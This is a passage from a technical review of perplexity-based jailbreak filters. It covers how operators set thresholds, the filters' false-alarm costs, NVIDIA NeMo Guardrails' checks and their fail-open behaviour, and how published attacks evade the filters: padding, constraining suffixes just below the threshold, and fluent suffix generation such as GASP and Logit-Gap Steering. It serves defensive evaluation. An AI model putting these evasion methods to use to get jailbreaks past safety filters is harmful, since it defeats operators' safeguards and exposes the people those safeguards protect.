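Since perplexity and compressed length are two forms of the same quantity, gzip might seem a cheap replacement for the language model. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, provide evidence against this from another field, the detection of machine-written text. They measured 200 samples of human and machine writing in both ways:

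| Text | Compressed size as a share of the original (gzip) | Perplexity (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.541 | 40.0 |
| Machine | 0.587 | 30.2 |

The machine text was more complex than the human text when measured with gzip, but simpler when measured with GPT-2. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models produce safe, probable continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. Varied wording leaves gzip fewer repeats to compress. GPT-2 has learned from millions of other pages which words tend to follow which, so a word that is new to the text can still be easy for it to predict.

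The evidence is modest. The table gives averages, and the groups overlap a good deal, with perplexity standard deviations of 19.3 for human text and 12.2 for machine text. Length may explain part of the gzip result, since the machine texts seem to have been shorter. Creanga and Dinu counted about 50 verbs per machine text and about 62 per human text, and they do not report matching the samples for length.

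GPT-2 perplexity and gzip ratio still disagree, as one would expect from how the two programs work, so one can't simply replace the other. A threshold on one score can't be converted into a threshold on the other, and the two may also rank texts differently, so an AUROC measured with GPT-2 doesn't predict how well gzip would perform. gzip is also less useful on short prompts. It adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to everything it compresses, which is 18% of a 100-byte prompt, and a 20-token suffix is too short to contain many repeats whether or not it makes sense. However, gzip does measure repetition within a single prompt well. A prompt that contains five copies of the same template compresses to little more than the size of one, so a low gzip ratio can reveal padding that lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt.

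## Setting the threshold and checking it on attacks that ignore the filter

Researchers have set the thresholds of perplexity filters using the highest score in a set of unattacked prompts, a target false positive rate, or samples of attacks. Two filters that compute the same score can behave very differently if their thresholds are set differently. Most of the attacks in the tests below are suffixes generated by GCG as published, without any attempt to evade a filter.

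### The highest score in a set of prompts

Jain and colleagues scored the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection, without any suffix, and set the threshold at the highest score. The filter therefore passes every original request, so if it blocks the same request with a suffix added, the suffix is the cause. This threshold suits an experiment on suffixes better than a public service, because AdvBench contains short English requests of one kind, while real users write many other kinds of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over five models. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop about one harmless query in ten, and would rather pass flagged prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing.

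The rule works much better when the calibration prompts resemble the real traffic. If a new harmless prompt comes from the same source as $n$ calibration prompts, each of the $n+1$ prompts is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

or about 1% with 100 prompts. Rates of 6.3% and 8.9% mostly reflect how little AdvBench resembles AlpacaEval.

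If the threshold has to let every calibration prompt through, adding more prompts can only raise it. Alon and Kamfonas found that some harmless prompts have ten times the perplexity of GCG attacks, so a large enough sample of real traffic would raise the threshold above the attacks' perplexity and let them through. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which studies attacks on the confidence that models state in their answers, still uses this rule, picking the lowest threshold that lets every original prompt through.

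The results also vary with the model the attack targets. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared nine guardrail methods, including a perplexity filter that used Llama 2 7B as the reference model. Its threshold was the highest score among 100 harmful requests. The filter let through 4% of the GCG prompts built against Vicuna-13B, but 62% of those built against Llama 3 8B. It cut the attack success rate from 89% to 3% on Vicuna, but only from 13% to 10% on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it must come from the suffixes, because the reference model and the threshold were the same in both cases.

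### A chosen false positive rate

An operator can instead choose what share of harmless prompts the filter may wrongly reject, score a sample of harmless prompts, and set the threshold at the matching percentile. This makes the false positive rate explicit and requires no attack samples. *LatentBreak* allows a rate of 0.5% on 600 harmless prompts from three public collections. Boreiko and colleagues allow 0.1% on ordinary text, and 99.9% of the prompts in a separate set of instructions also passed their filter.

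Low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. With 600 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.5% means three prompts exceed the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, even if the sample represents the traffic perfectly. An operator who scores $n$ harmless prompts with no false alarms can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 0.04% would take about 7,500 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

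The prompts used to set the threshold also matter. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for AI agents, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it uses to report results, and states that this favors the detectors. A live service has to choose its threshold before it receives the traffic it will filter.

With a windowed filter, the threshold also has to allow for the length of the text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of prompt injections that wait for a trigger, gives the arithmetic. If each window has a false positive rate of $p$ and the filter flags a document when any of its $N$ windows exceeds the threshold, the rate for the whole document is

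$$\alpha = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A document of 2,000 words has 402 windows in that study's setup, so a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document. Solving for $p$ gives the rate to aim for in each window:

$$p = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

A rate of 1% per document requires a rate of about 0.0025% per window, or one in 40,000. The formula treats windows as independent, but overlapping windows share most of their tokens, so the real increase is smaller.

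An operator can avoid the calculation by calibrating on the highest window score of each complete prompt, as *LatentBreak* does. This works only if the calibration prompts are about as long as the real ones. A service that handles both one-line questions and long documents needs a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

### Thresholds from attack samples in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes two perplexity checks that both use GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains how the company chose the checks' default thresholds from samples of attacks.

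One check computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. This threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of the 50 and wrongly flags 0.04% of a set of non-jailbreak prompts.

The detection rate is weak evidence about new attacks, because setting the threshold at the second-lowest of 50 scores guarantees that the filter misses one of them. For new GCG prompts made in the same way, the expected detection rate is $1 - 2/51$, or 96%, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. The false positive rate is better evidence, since NVIDIA measured it on prompts that were not used to set the threshold. Setting the threshold from attack samples doesn't control the number of false alarms, and the threshold fits only attacks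 that resemble the sample. An operator can control false alarms, whatever attackers do, by calibrating on harmless prompts instead.

The other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79, so it catches long, predictable text. A GCG prompt with a perplexity of 1,000 would need a length of nearly 90,000 to be flagged. The check is better suited to long jailbreaks that people write by hand.

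NVIDIA took this threshold from the mean ratio for jailbreaks in several public datasets. The harmless prompts came from the same datasets, plus 1,000 from a general instruction set. The ratios were distributed as follows:

| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
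| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The mean is a poor threshold because a few very high ratios pull it well above the median. A threshold at the mean catches 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of the harmless prompts. A threshold at the jailbreaks' median would catch half of them, with a false positive rate between 7.44% and 25%. A threshold of 12.90 would catch three quarters but also flag more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. The highest ratio belongs to a harmless prompt, so no threshold can catch any jailbreaks without also flagging a harmless prompt.

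NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand and found that some were mislabeled, so the true rate is probably a little below 7.44%. Many of the others resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot.

### Detection of unmodified GCG suffixes

Alon and Kamfonas tested perplexity on a much larger set of attacks. They used 1,407 GCG prompts optimized against Vicuna-7B, covering 67 harmful requests with about 20 suffixes each. Generating these prompts took 50 hours on one A100 GPU. They also included human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and Python tasks. They held back a quarter of the attacks and 15% of the harmless prompts for the final test.

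The held-back data contained 359 real GCG prompts, not counting ten that still had the dummy suffix. The classifier that combines perplexity with length caught 355 of them but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

For simple thresholds on perplexity, Alon and Kamfonas report only $F_2$ scores, but one can recover approximate counts from these. In terms of attacks caught ($TP$), attacks missed ($FN$) and false alarms ($FP$),

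$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

They report each score with and without the human-written jailbreaks: 83.3% and 87.0% at a threshold of 400, and 87.2% and 91.6% at 1,000. If neither threshold catches any human-written jailbreak, each pair of scores gives two equations with two unknowns. The ranges below allow for rounding in the published scores.

| Rule | GCG prompts caught, out of 359 | False alarms among about 26,000 harmless prompts |
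|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 351 to 359 | 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 327 to 342 | 20 to 90 |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 355 | about 1 |

A threshold of 400 thus catches nearly every GCG prompt at a false positive rate of about 1%. Raising it to 1,000 misses roughly 25 more attacks but avoids about 200 false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas found that a threshold of about 1,000 maximizes $F_2$, but the best threshold depends on how common attacks are. More than 1% of their test prompts were attacks. A service where attacks are a hundred times rarer would have a hundred times as many false alarms for each attack, so its best threshold would be higher.

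Two features of the data make the classifier's near-perfect result somewhat less convincing. Two thirds of the harmless prompts came from a single instruction dataset, so the false positive rate mainly reflects performance on that dataset. All the GCG prompts were built from only 67 requests, so the same requests probably appeared in both the training and the test data.

In other tests, too, filters caught almost all unmodified GCG suffixes. Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on five models. Without a filter, the attack success rate was 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. The windowed filter caught every attack on all five models, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one of them. In the *LatentBreak* experiments, which used 159 harmful requests, a sliding window reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all 13 models. Without the filter, the rate was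 as high as 89.9%, on Vicuna-13B, but it was already zero on three of the models. Boreiko and colleagues report that their word-pair filter also effectively removes GCG in its original form.

Wang and colleagues' 62% pass rate on Llama 3 is the exception. Their filter scored the whole prompt, which lets the readable request dilute the suffix's score, and they set the threshold from a maximum. On the same model, *LatentBreak*'s windowed filter stopped every GCG attack that had succeeded without it, but those were only 1.9% of attempts. Operators should therefore test the exact combination of score, reference model and threshold they will use.

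### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. If all 100 are GCG prompts, NeMo's prefix and suffix check catches about 98 of them. It also flags about 400 harmless prompts, or 0.04% of the other 999,900. If the attacks are instead a mixture like NVIDIA's jailbreak data, the length-per-perplexity check catches about 31 and raises about 74,400 false alarms.

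The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all prompts that are attacks, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. The same calculation for two other filters gives:

| Filter | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, prefix and suffix | 98 | 400 | 20% |
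| Alon and Kamfonas, perplexity above 1,000 | about 93 | about 2,000 | about 4% |
| Jain and colleagues, windowed | 100 | 88,700 | 0.1% |
| NeMo, length per perplexity | 31 | 74,400 | 0.04% |

The false positive rates come from different collections of harmless prompts, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the differences are too large for the data alone to explain. Every row except the last assumes GCG attacks. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, the same as the share of attacks in the traffic. Better detection would hardly help, since raising NeMo's detection rate from 98% to 100% would catch two more attacks, whereas halving its false positive rate would remove 200 false alarms.

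The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged prompts. At one minute each, reviewing the 498 prompts flagged by NeMo's prefix and suffix check would take a little over eight hours, while reviewing those flagged by its length-per-perplexity check would take about 1,240 hours. If the service blocks flagged prompts, the prefix and suffix check rejects one harmless prompt in 2,500, and the length-per-perplexity check rejects one in 13. An operator can also send flagged prompts to a slower and more accurate classifier.

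NVIDIA's example configuration sets thresholds for both checks, so a service that copies it also gets the second check's false alarms. Raising the length-per-perplexity threshold above 3,418.62, the highest value among NVIDIA's harmless prompts, would stop that check from flagging similar traffic.

AI agents make the problem worse because a filter may have to screen every result a tool returns. *Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that harmless results far outnumber injected ones, so the filter's detection rate matters at a low false positive rate. If a task involves 20 harmless tool results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter interrupts about 18% of such tasks.

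### Which harmless prompts the filter flags

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between types of text. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on four sets of harmless prompts. The filter flagged five of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval (0.62%) and none in the other three sets: the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the programming tasks in HumanEval, and the harmless requests that sound harmful in OR-Bench. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a guardrail that uses a language model to find harmful passages flagged 22% of the OR-Bench prompts. Perplexity has an advantage on such prompts because the filter doesn't check their subject.

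The results on code and mathematics are less reassuring than they look. The filter that Zhang and colleagues tested had a lenient threshold, letting through 62% of GCG prompts. On AlpacaEval, it flagged far fewer prompts than Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, which flagged 8.9% on average. HumanEval also consists of tidy Python functions with English descriptions, while people paste in much messier material, such as error logs. NVIDIA warns that both of its checks produce significantly more false positives on code and other non-English text, though it gives no rates.

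Text in other languages can score too high or too low. The word-pair filter rejects most Finnish prompts but no Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues used Llama 2 as the reference model, and all 315 Bengali jailbreaks in their test passed, probably because the tokenizer splits many Bengali characters into bytes, as it does with Chinese. An operator whose users write in several languages should measure false positives and detection separately for each language.

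Perplexity is undefined for some very short prompts. Alon and Kamfonas list 33, each a single word or character, including "yes", "continue" and "thanks". GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so a one-token prompt gives no predictions to average. The software returns "not a number", which most programming languages treat as not exceeding any threshold, so the prompt passes. This does no harm, since one token is too short to contain a suffix.

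Perplexity scores are unreliable for prompts of only a few words. NeMo's prefix and suffix check skips prompts of 20 words or fewer to avoid false alarms, so it also skips any attack that short. Alon and Kamfonas point out that the one-word prompts make sense as part of a conversation. An operator could therefore give the reference model the earlier messages as context and score only the new one.

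### Speed and outages

NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the perplexity checks as a cheap and fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. When a check flags a prompt, the chatbot refuses without calling its main model at all. Harmless prompts still have to wait for the score. NVIDIA timed ten prompts of between 5 and 2,048 tokens and reports these averages:

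| Setup | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate server (Docker) | 2,057 ms | 115 ms |
| Inside the chatbot's own process | 3,227 ms | 157 ms |

NVIDIA recommends the separate server for real services and the other arrangement only for testing. At these speeds, a million prompts would take about 32 hours on a GPU or 571 hours on a CPU. Short chat messages should take less time than average. Prompts of more than 1,024 tokens take longer because they exceed GPT-2's maximum input.

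A two-second delay is noticeable in a chat, and the software uses a CPU by default, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*. An operator with a GPU must select it in the settings.

Larger reference models need more memory but can still be fast. The perplexity filter that Zhang and colleagues tested took 0.20 seconds per prompt and used about 21 GB of GPU memory. A guardrail that reasons about each prompt in words took 11.9 seconds in the same test.

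A detector on a separate server can also fail. If it is unreachable, times out or returns an error, NeMo's check fails open, letting the request through to the chatbot. The software logs the failure but returns no error to the application that sent the request, so users and developers may not notice that the protection is gone.

Failing open is defensible when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, and the detector is down for an hour. About four attacks would go unscreened, while blocking everything would turn away about 42,000 prompts. The calculation changes if attackers learn of the outage or can cause one. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and to add other checks that don't depend on an external service. Operators should also test the time limit with the longest prompts they accept, since longer prompts take longer to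 score and the attacker chooses the length.

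## Suffixes optimized to read fluently

In 2023, a perplexity filter seemed likely to stop even an attacker with full knowledge of it. When Jain and colleagues tested such an attacker, its search could not reliably find suffixes that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. This surprised them, because attacks on images easily meet two goals at once. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values in an image by tiny amounts, but can only swap whole tokens in a suffix, which has perhaps 20 of them. Jain and colleagues left open whether better search methods would change the result, and several methods have since done so.

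### Adding perplexity to the objective

GCG minimizes a single quantity, the surprisal of the target reply. Jain and colleagues added a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ rises with perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. They tried weights from 0 to 1 on 100 AdvBench requests. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. They could not raise the weight much further, because the suffixes then worked less well than the harmful request alone.

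Shorter suffixes did better. The table gives their results at a weight of 0.1 with a ten-token window. The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that whether a suffix passes the filter is independent of whether it jailbreaks the model.

| Suffix length | Success without the filter | Passes the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
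| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

So even in 2023, perhaps one ten-token attack in six would have gotten past the stronger filter. Some of those attacks might have succeeded without the suffix, because the models in this study had weak safety training and sometimes complied with the request alone.

The search probably failed because it minimized a weighted sum and changed only one token at a time, not because readable suffixes are scarce. The weighted sum can reject a useful swap even if the suffix would still have passed the filter comfortably. For example, with weights of 0.9 on the target loss and 0.1 on the suffix's average surprisal, a swap that lowers the loss by 0.02 and raises the surprisal by 0.3 nats changes the total by $-0.018 + 0.03 = +0.012$, so the search rejects it. Changing one token at a time is a problem because replacing a single word in a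 readable sentence usually makes it less readable, so the search gets stuck. Later attacks avoid one or both of these problems, and some don't need a readable suffix at all.

### Padding the prompt with predictable text

An attacker facing a whole-prompt filter can leave the suffix as gibberish and lower the prompt's average perplexity with the text around it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* did this in an experiment that forbids only outputs containing the word "purple", which avoids disputes over what counts as harmful. The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each to avoid the word, then found GCG suffixes that made them use it anyway. Adding a perplexity filter stopped all of these attacks.

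To beat the filter, the researchers put five copies of a bland story about a shopping trip in front of the prompt. The defense then stopped none of the attacks on an instruction-tuned Llama, 6.7% of those on Vicuna and 24.2% of those on Llama 2.

Nearly all the padded attacks had lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts, so a lower limit on perplexity would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers therefore went too far in concluding that no classifier based on perplexity and length could defend against these attacks. However, an attacker can get around a lower limit by using fewer copies of the story, which brings the average back into the normal range. Windowed scoring is a better defense, because the suffix itself is as odd as it was without the padding.

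Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, padded the prompt with copies of the harmful request itself. Their main contribution is a faster way to generate suffixes. GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, but they found that many discarded candidates work, while some low-loss suffixes fail because the first word of the reply still begins a refusal. They collected working suffixes for 318 requests and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them to generate more. The model produces 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds, and with 200 tries per request it jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 99 of 100 requests.

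Liao and Sun repeated the request to get past a perplexity filter. With 100 suffixes per request, their method had a success rate of 80%, against 0% for GCG. The comparison somewhat favors their method, since GCG normally produces one suffix per request. Their suffixes are still gibberish, so a windowed filter should catch most of them.

### Staying just below the threshold

Padding does not help against a windowed filter, but the suffix still does not have to read well. It only has to score below the threshold. Boreiko and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit:

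$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_t \mathrm{PPL}_t(s) < T$$

where $s$ is the suffix, $\mathrm{PPL}_t$ is the perplexity of the window that starts at token $t$, and $T$ is the filter's threshold. Below the limit, perplexity costs the attacker nothing, so the search can use all the oddness the filter allows.

They built this limit into several attacks. For GCG, they considered only swaps that pass the filter. They also adapted PRS, an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that puts the request and a suffix inside a hand-written template, changes suffix tokens at random, and keeps any change that makes the target opening more likely. The adapted version keeps a change only if the prompt also passes the filter, and it draws new tokens from the 100,000 most likely word pairs.

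Boreiko and colleagues tested the attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models, all with a system prompt that tells the model to be safe. The filter was their word-pair filter, at the threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
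| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (requests reworded by another model) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (suffixes built from likely tokens) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter cut PRS's success rate by 89 percentage points when the attacker ignored it, but by only 7 when the attacker adapted to it. PRS and GCG, which had seemed the easiest attacks to filter, remained the strongest after adaptation. Newer models were no safer than older ones. Adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests with Llama-2-7B and on 96% with Llama-3.1-8B.

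The adapted suffixes are not fluent. On Llama-2-7B, the median word-pair perplexity of PRS suffixes fell from 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold of 38,276. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still far above that of any ordinary sentence. Boreiko and colleagues set the windowed threshold for a filter based on Llama 2 at 5,000, so that filter would catch a typical adapted suffix.

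An attacker can adapt to that filter too. In a smaller test with 50 requests on Llama-2-7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time against the word-pair filter. It also succeeded 62% of the time when the researchers used the Llama 2 filter as the limit instead, although they allowed that search only a tenth as many steps to save computing time.

The two filters differed in strictness, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2023 one. Jain and colleagues used a threshold that flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the word-pair filter until it let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. A strict filter can therefore still hold back this kind of attack. But the 5% rejection rate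 probably applies to each eight-token stretch, and a prompt contains many of those, so the filter would reject more harmless prompts than most public services could accept.

### Building the suffix from likely tokens

A stricter threshold is less useful against fluent suffixes. Attackers can write these from left to right, as a language model does, instead of repairing gibberish.

Zhu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in an attack called AutoDAN, which unfortunately shares its name with the template-evolving attack in the table above. At each position, it scores a candidate token $t$ on two things, roughly

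$$w \ln p(x^\star \mid x_{<i}, t) + \ln p(t \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x^\star$ is the target opening of the reply. The first term is high if the token makes the opening more likely, and the second is high if the token is a natural continuation of the text so far. This is still a weighted sum, like the 2023 penalty. But the search never has to change a word in the middle of a finished sentence, so it can choose from many natural continuations at every step.

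BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, drops the fluency term. It samples candidate tokens from the model's own predictions and ranks them only by how likely they make the target opening. The sampling keeps the suffix fluent because it rarely picks tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability. In the version that Boreiko and colleagues ran, each step samples 15 possible next tokens for each of 15 partial suffixes and keeps the best 15 of the resulting 225, until the suffixes have 40 tokens. This search evaluates about 8,800 candidates in total, compared with 256,000 for GCG at the settings in the same study.

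The filter hardly affected BEAST, but BEAST was already a weak attack, succeeding on 32% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 3% with Llama-2-7B. Restricting the search to likely tokens removes most of the strings that could jailbreak a well-trained model, and 8,800 candidates may be too few to find the rest. So the 2023 belief survived for a while in a weaker form: fluent suffixes existed but worked mainly on models with little safety training.

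### Training a model to write suffixes

AdvPrompter (2024) trains a language model to write suffixes, so it can reuse what it learned from earlier requests instead of starting a new search for each one. According to Basani and Zhang (2024) in *GASP*, the training alternates between searching for strong suffixes with the method of Zhu and colleagues and fine-tuning the model on what the search finds. Once trained, the model produces a suffix for a new request almost immediately.

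Basani and Zhang built their own attack on the same plan, but without access to the target model's internals. They state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{e}\ p_\theta(y \mid x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\text{nat}}(x+e) \geq \gamma$$

where $x$ is the request, $e$ is the suffix, $y$ is the harmful reply, and $p_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability of the text as natural language. This has the same form as the limit used by Boreiko and colleagues, with natural language in place of a particular filter. The procedure itself does not calculate $p_{\text{nat}}$, though. It gets readable suffixes from a writer that has mostly seen readable examples.

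Training has three stages. First, the suffix writer learns to imitate readable suffixes that an uncensored language model wrote for several hundred harmful requests. Second, the attack searches for suffixes that work on the target model. It represents each of the writer's suffixes as a vector, taken from the writer's internal state, so that similar suffixes lie close together. It tries a suffix on the target, and another language model grades the reply against 21 questions about harm. The attack then fits a statistical model to predict the grades of untried suffixes, and next tries one with a high predicted grade or a very uncertain one. This technique, Bayesian optimization, saves queries by skipping suffixes that resemble known failures. Third, the writer trains on the ranked results to favor the kinds of suffix that worked.

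GASP's measured success depends heavily on the grader. With ten tries per request on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 71% of requests according to the grader that also guides its search, but on 34% according to StrongREJECT, an independent grader. On Mistral-7B, a less guarded model, the two graders gave similar rates, 82% and 84%. An attack that trains on one grader's scores can learn to exploit that grader's mistakes, so the lower figure for Llama 3 is the safer estimate. GASP's advantage over AdvPrompter also varies by benchmark. With ten tries on Llama-2-7B, GASP succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests, compared with 51% for AdvPrompter, but on HarmBench requests the rates were 38% for GASP and 39% for AdvPrompter.

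Basani and Zhang provide better evidence that GASP's prompts are readable than that they pass a perplexity filter. In a survey of 52 people comparing four attacks, 79% rated GASP's prompts the easiest to read, and GCG's were among the hardest. None of the five defenses in their main tests was a perplexity filter. Readable prompts usually have low perplexity, but a windowed filter can flag a prompt for one odd phrase that a human reader would overlook.

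### Joining phrases the model would write anyway

*Logit-Gap Steering*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, has the clearest test of fluent suffixes against a perplexity filter. The attack concentrates on the first token of the reply. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token before converting the scores into probabilities. The attack measures the gap between the best refusing token and the best agreeing one:

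$$\Delta_0 = \ell_{\text{refuse}} - \ell_{\text{agree}}$$

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On 520 harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B had a median gap of 0.8 before safety training and 12.7 after it, so refusing was about twice as likely as agreeing before training and over 300,000 times as likely afterwards. On this account, a suffix succeeds if it reduces the gap to zero or below.

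The search for such a suffix considers only tokens to which the model assigns a probability of at least one in 10,000 at that point, which leaves between 30 and 99 candidates. It scores each by how much it is predicted to narrow the gap and adds the best ones until their predicted total covers the gap. One variant follows the model's most likely continuations and collects entire phrases that sound agreeable. The attack then tries the best five pieces in all 120 orders. The resulting suffixes mostly read like a chatbot offering to help, and they end with an affirmative opener.

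The researchers found eight suffixes for each of three model families, using only the smallest model in each, and tested them on 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if any of the eight suffixes worked. For comparison, they made sets of eight GCG suffixes and eight strings of random characters, with an affirmative opener after each. The filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocked it if the perplexity exceeded 1,000, the threshold Alon and Kamfonas had found best.

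| Set of eight suffixes | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-gap | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |

The filter works against GCG but does little to stop the fluent suffixes. When the reference model was GPT-2, which was not used in the search, the success rate after filtering was 13.9% for GCG and 76.4% for the fluent suffixes.

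The bottom row of the table is more surprising, because random characters are not fluent at all, yet their perplexity was only 871. There are about 95 printable characters, so a random one carries about 4.6 nats. The random strings were 119 characters long and took up about 85 tokens, so even a perfect predictor would give them a perplexity of around 600. GCG suffixes score much higher because the search chooses from tens of thousands of tokens instead of 95 characters. A threshold of 1,000 is therefore too high to catch random typing, let alone attacks written in sentences.

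The opener largely explains why random strings succeed as often as they do. With a single try, all three kinds of suffix averaged about 31% success, while an opener alone averaged 35% over the same 13 models. The logit-gap suffixes do better only with several tries, because different ones tend to fail on different requests. The difference is greatest on models that resist the opener. On Qwen2.5-72B, eight tries succeeded on 37.9% of requests with the logit-gap suffixes, 4.6% with GCG and 2.1% with random characters.

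The absolute success rates are probably too high because the judge was a small Qwen model. The researchers estimate that without the filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stricter judge, would have given success rates of 58% for the logit-gap suffixes and 50% for GCG. The choice of judge hardly matters for measuring the filter's effect, since the same judge graded the replies with and without the filter.

A windowed filter might do better, but *Logit-Gap Steering* reports no test of one. It suggests scoring only the suffix. But most of the logit-gap suffixes have a perplexity of about 20 to 40 on their own, which is lower than that of many harmless prompts. A few score 720 or 3,086, and the joins between phrases may also stand out in a short window. A windowed filter would probably remove some of the eight suffixes and leave the attacker with the others.

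### What the filter still costs an attacker

In 2023, the main reason for optimism was the amount of computation the search required. Jain and colleagues noted that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. The filter does increase the computation PRS needs. Boreiko and colleagues measured these medians per request on Llama-2-7B. The last column assumes a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second.

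| Filter | Operations | Approximate GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 6 minutes |
| Word pairs | $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 9 minutes |
| Llama 2, windowed | $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 39 minutes |

An increase from 6 minutes to 39 might discourage someone who wants thousands of different jailbreaks, but not someone who wants only one. The figures also exclude the human work of writing the PRS template.

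Fluent suffixes may take no extra computation to find. The logit-gap search takes about two minutes on one A100 GPU to find all eight suffixes for a model family, and the attacker can reuse them on any request. The original GCG search takes about five hours to find one reusable suffix. Part of that difference comes from GCG's age, since a faster modern version needs only about 17 times as much computation to produce a set of suffixes as the logit-gap search does. Limiting the search to likely tokens, as a perplexity filter pushes attackers to do, reduces the computation because there are so few of them.

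The number of queries is a more serious problem for the attacker, because fluent attacks often need several tries and each one leaves a harmful request in a commercial operator's logs. As measured by its own grader, GASP succeeded on 6% of requests with Llama-3-8B at the first try and on 71% within ten. An operator who suspends accounts after a few refused requests would stop many such attacks. The perplexity filter does little to help identify these accounts, because it does not flag fluent attempts, and an attacker can check a prompt against a copy of a public reference model before sending it. Jain and colleagues suggested using the filter to identify malicious users, but this would work mainly on careless ones. The queries themselves are cheap. Basani and Zhang spent about five dollars in total on their attacks against commercial models.

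The loss in success rate depends on the target model. Adapting to the word-pair filter lowered PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but by only one percentage point on Llama-3.1-8B. Fewer suffixes work on models with strong safety training, so a filter that removes some of them has more effect. The success rate of the logit-gap suffixes fell by less than one point on average.

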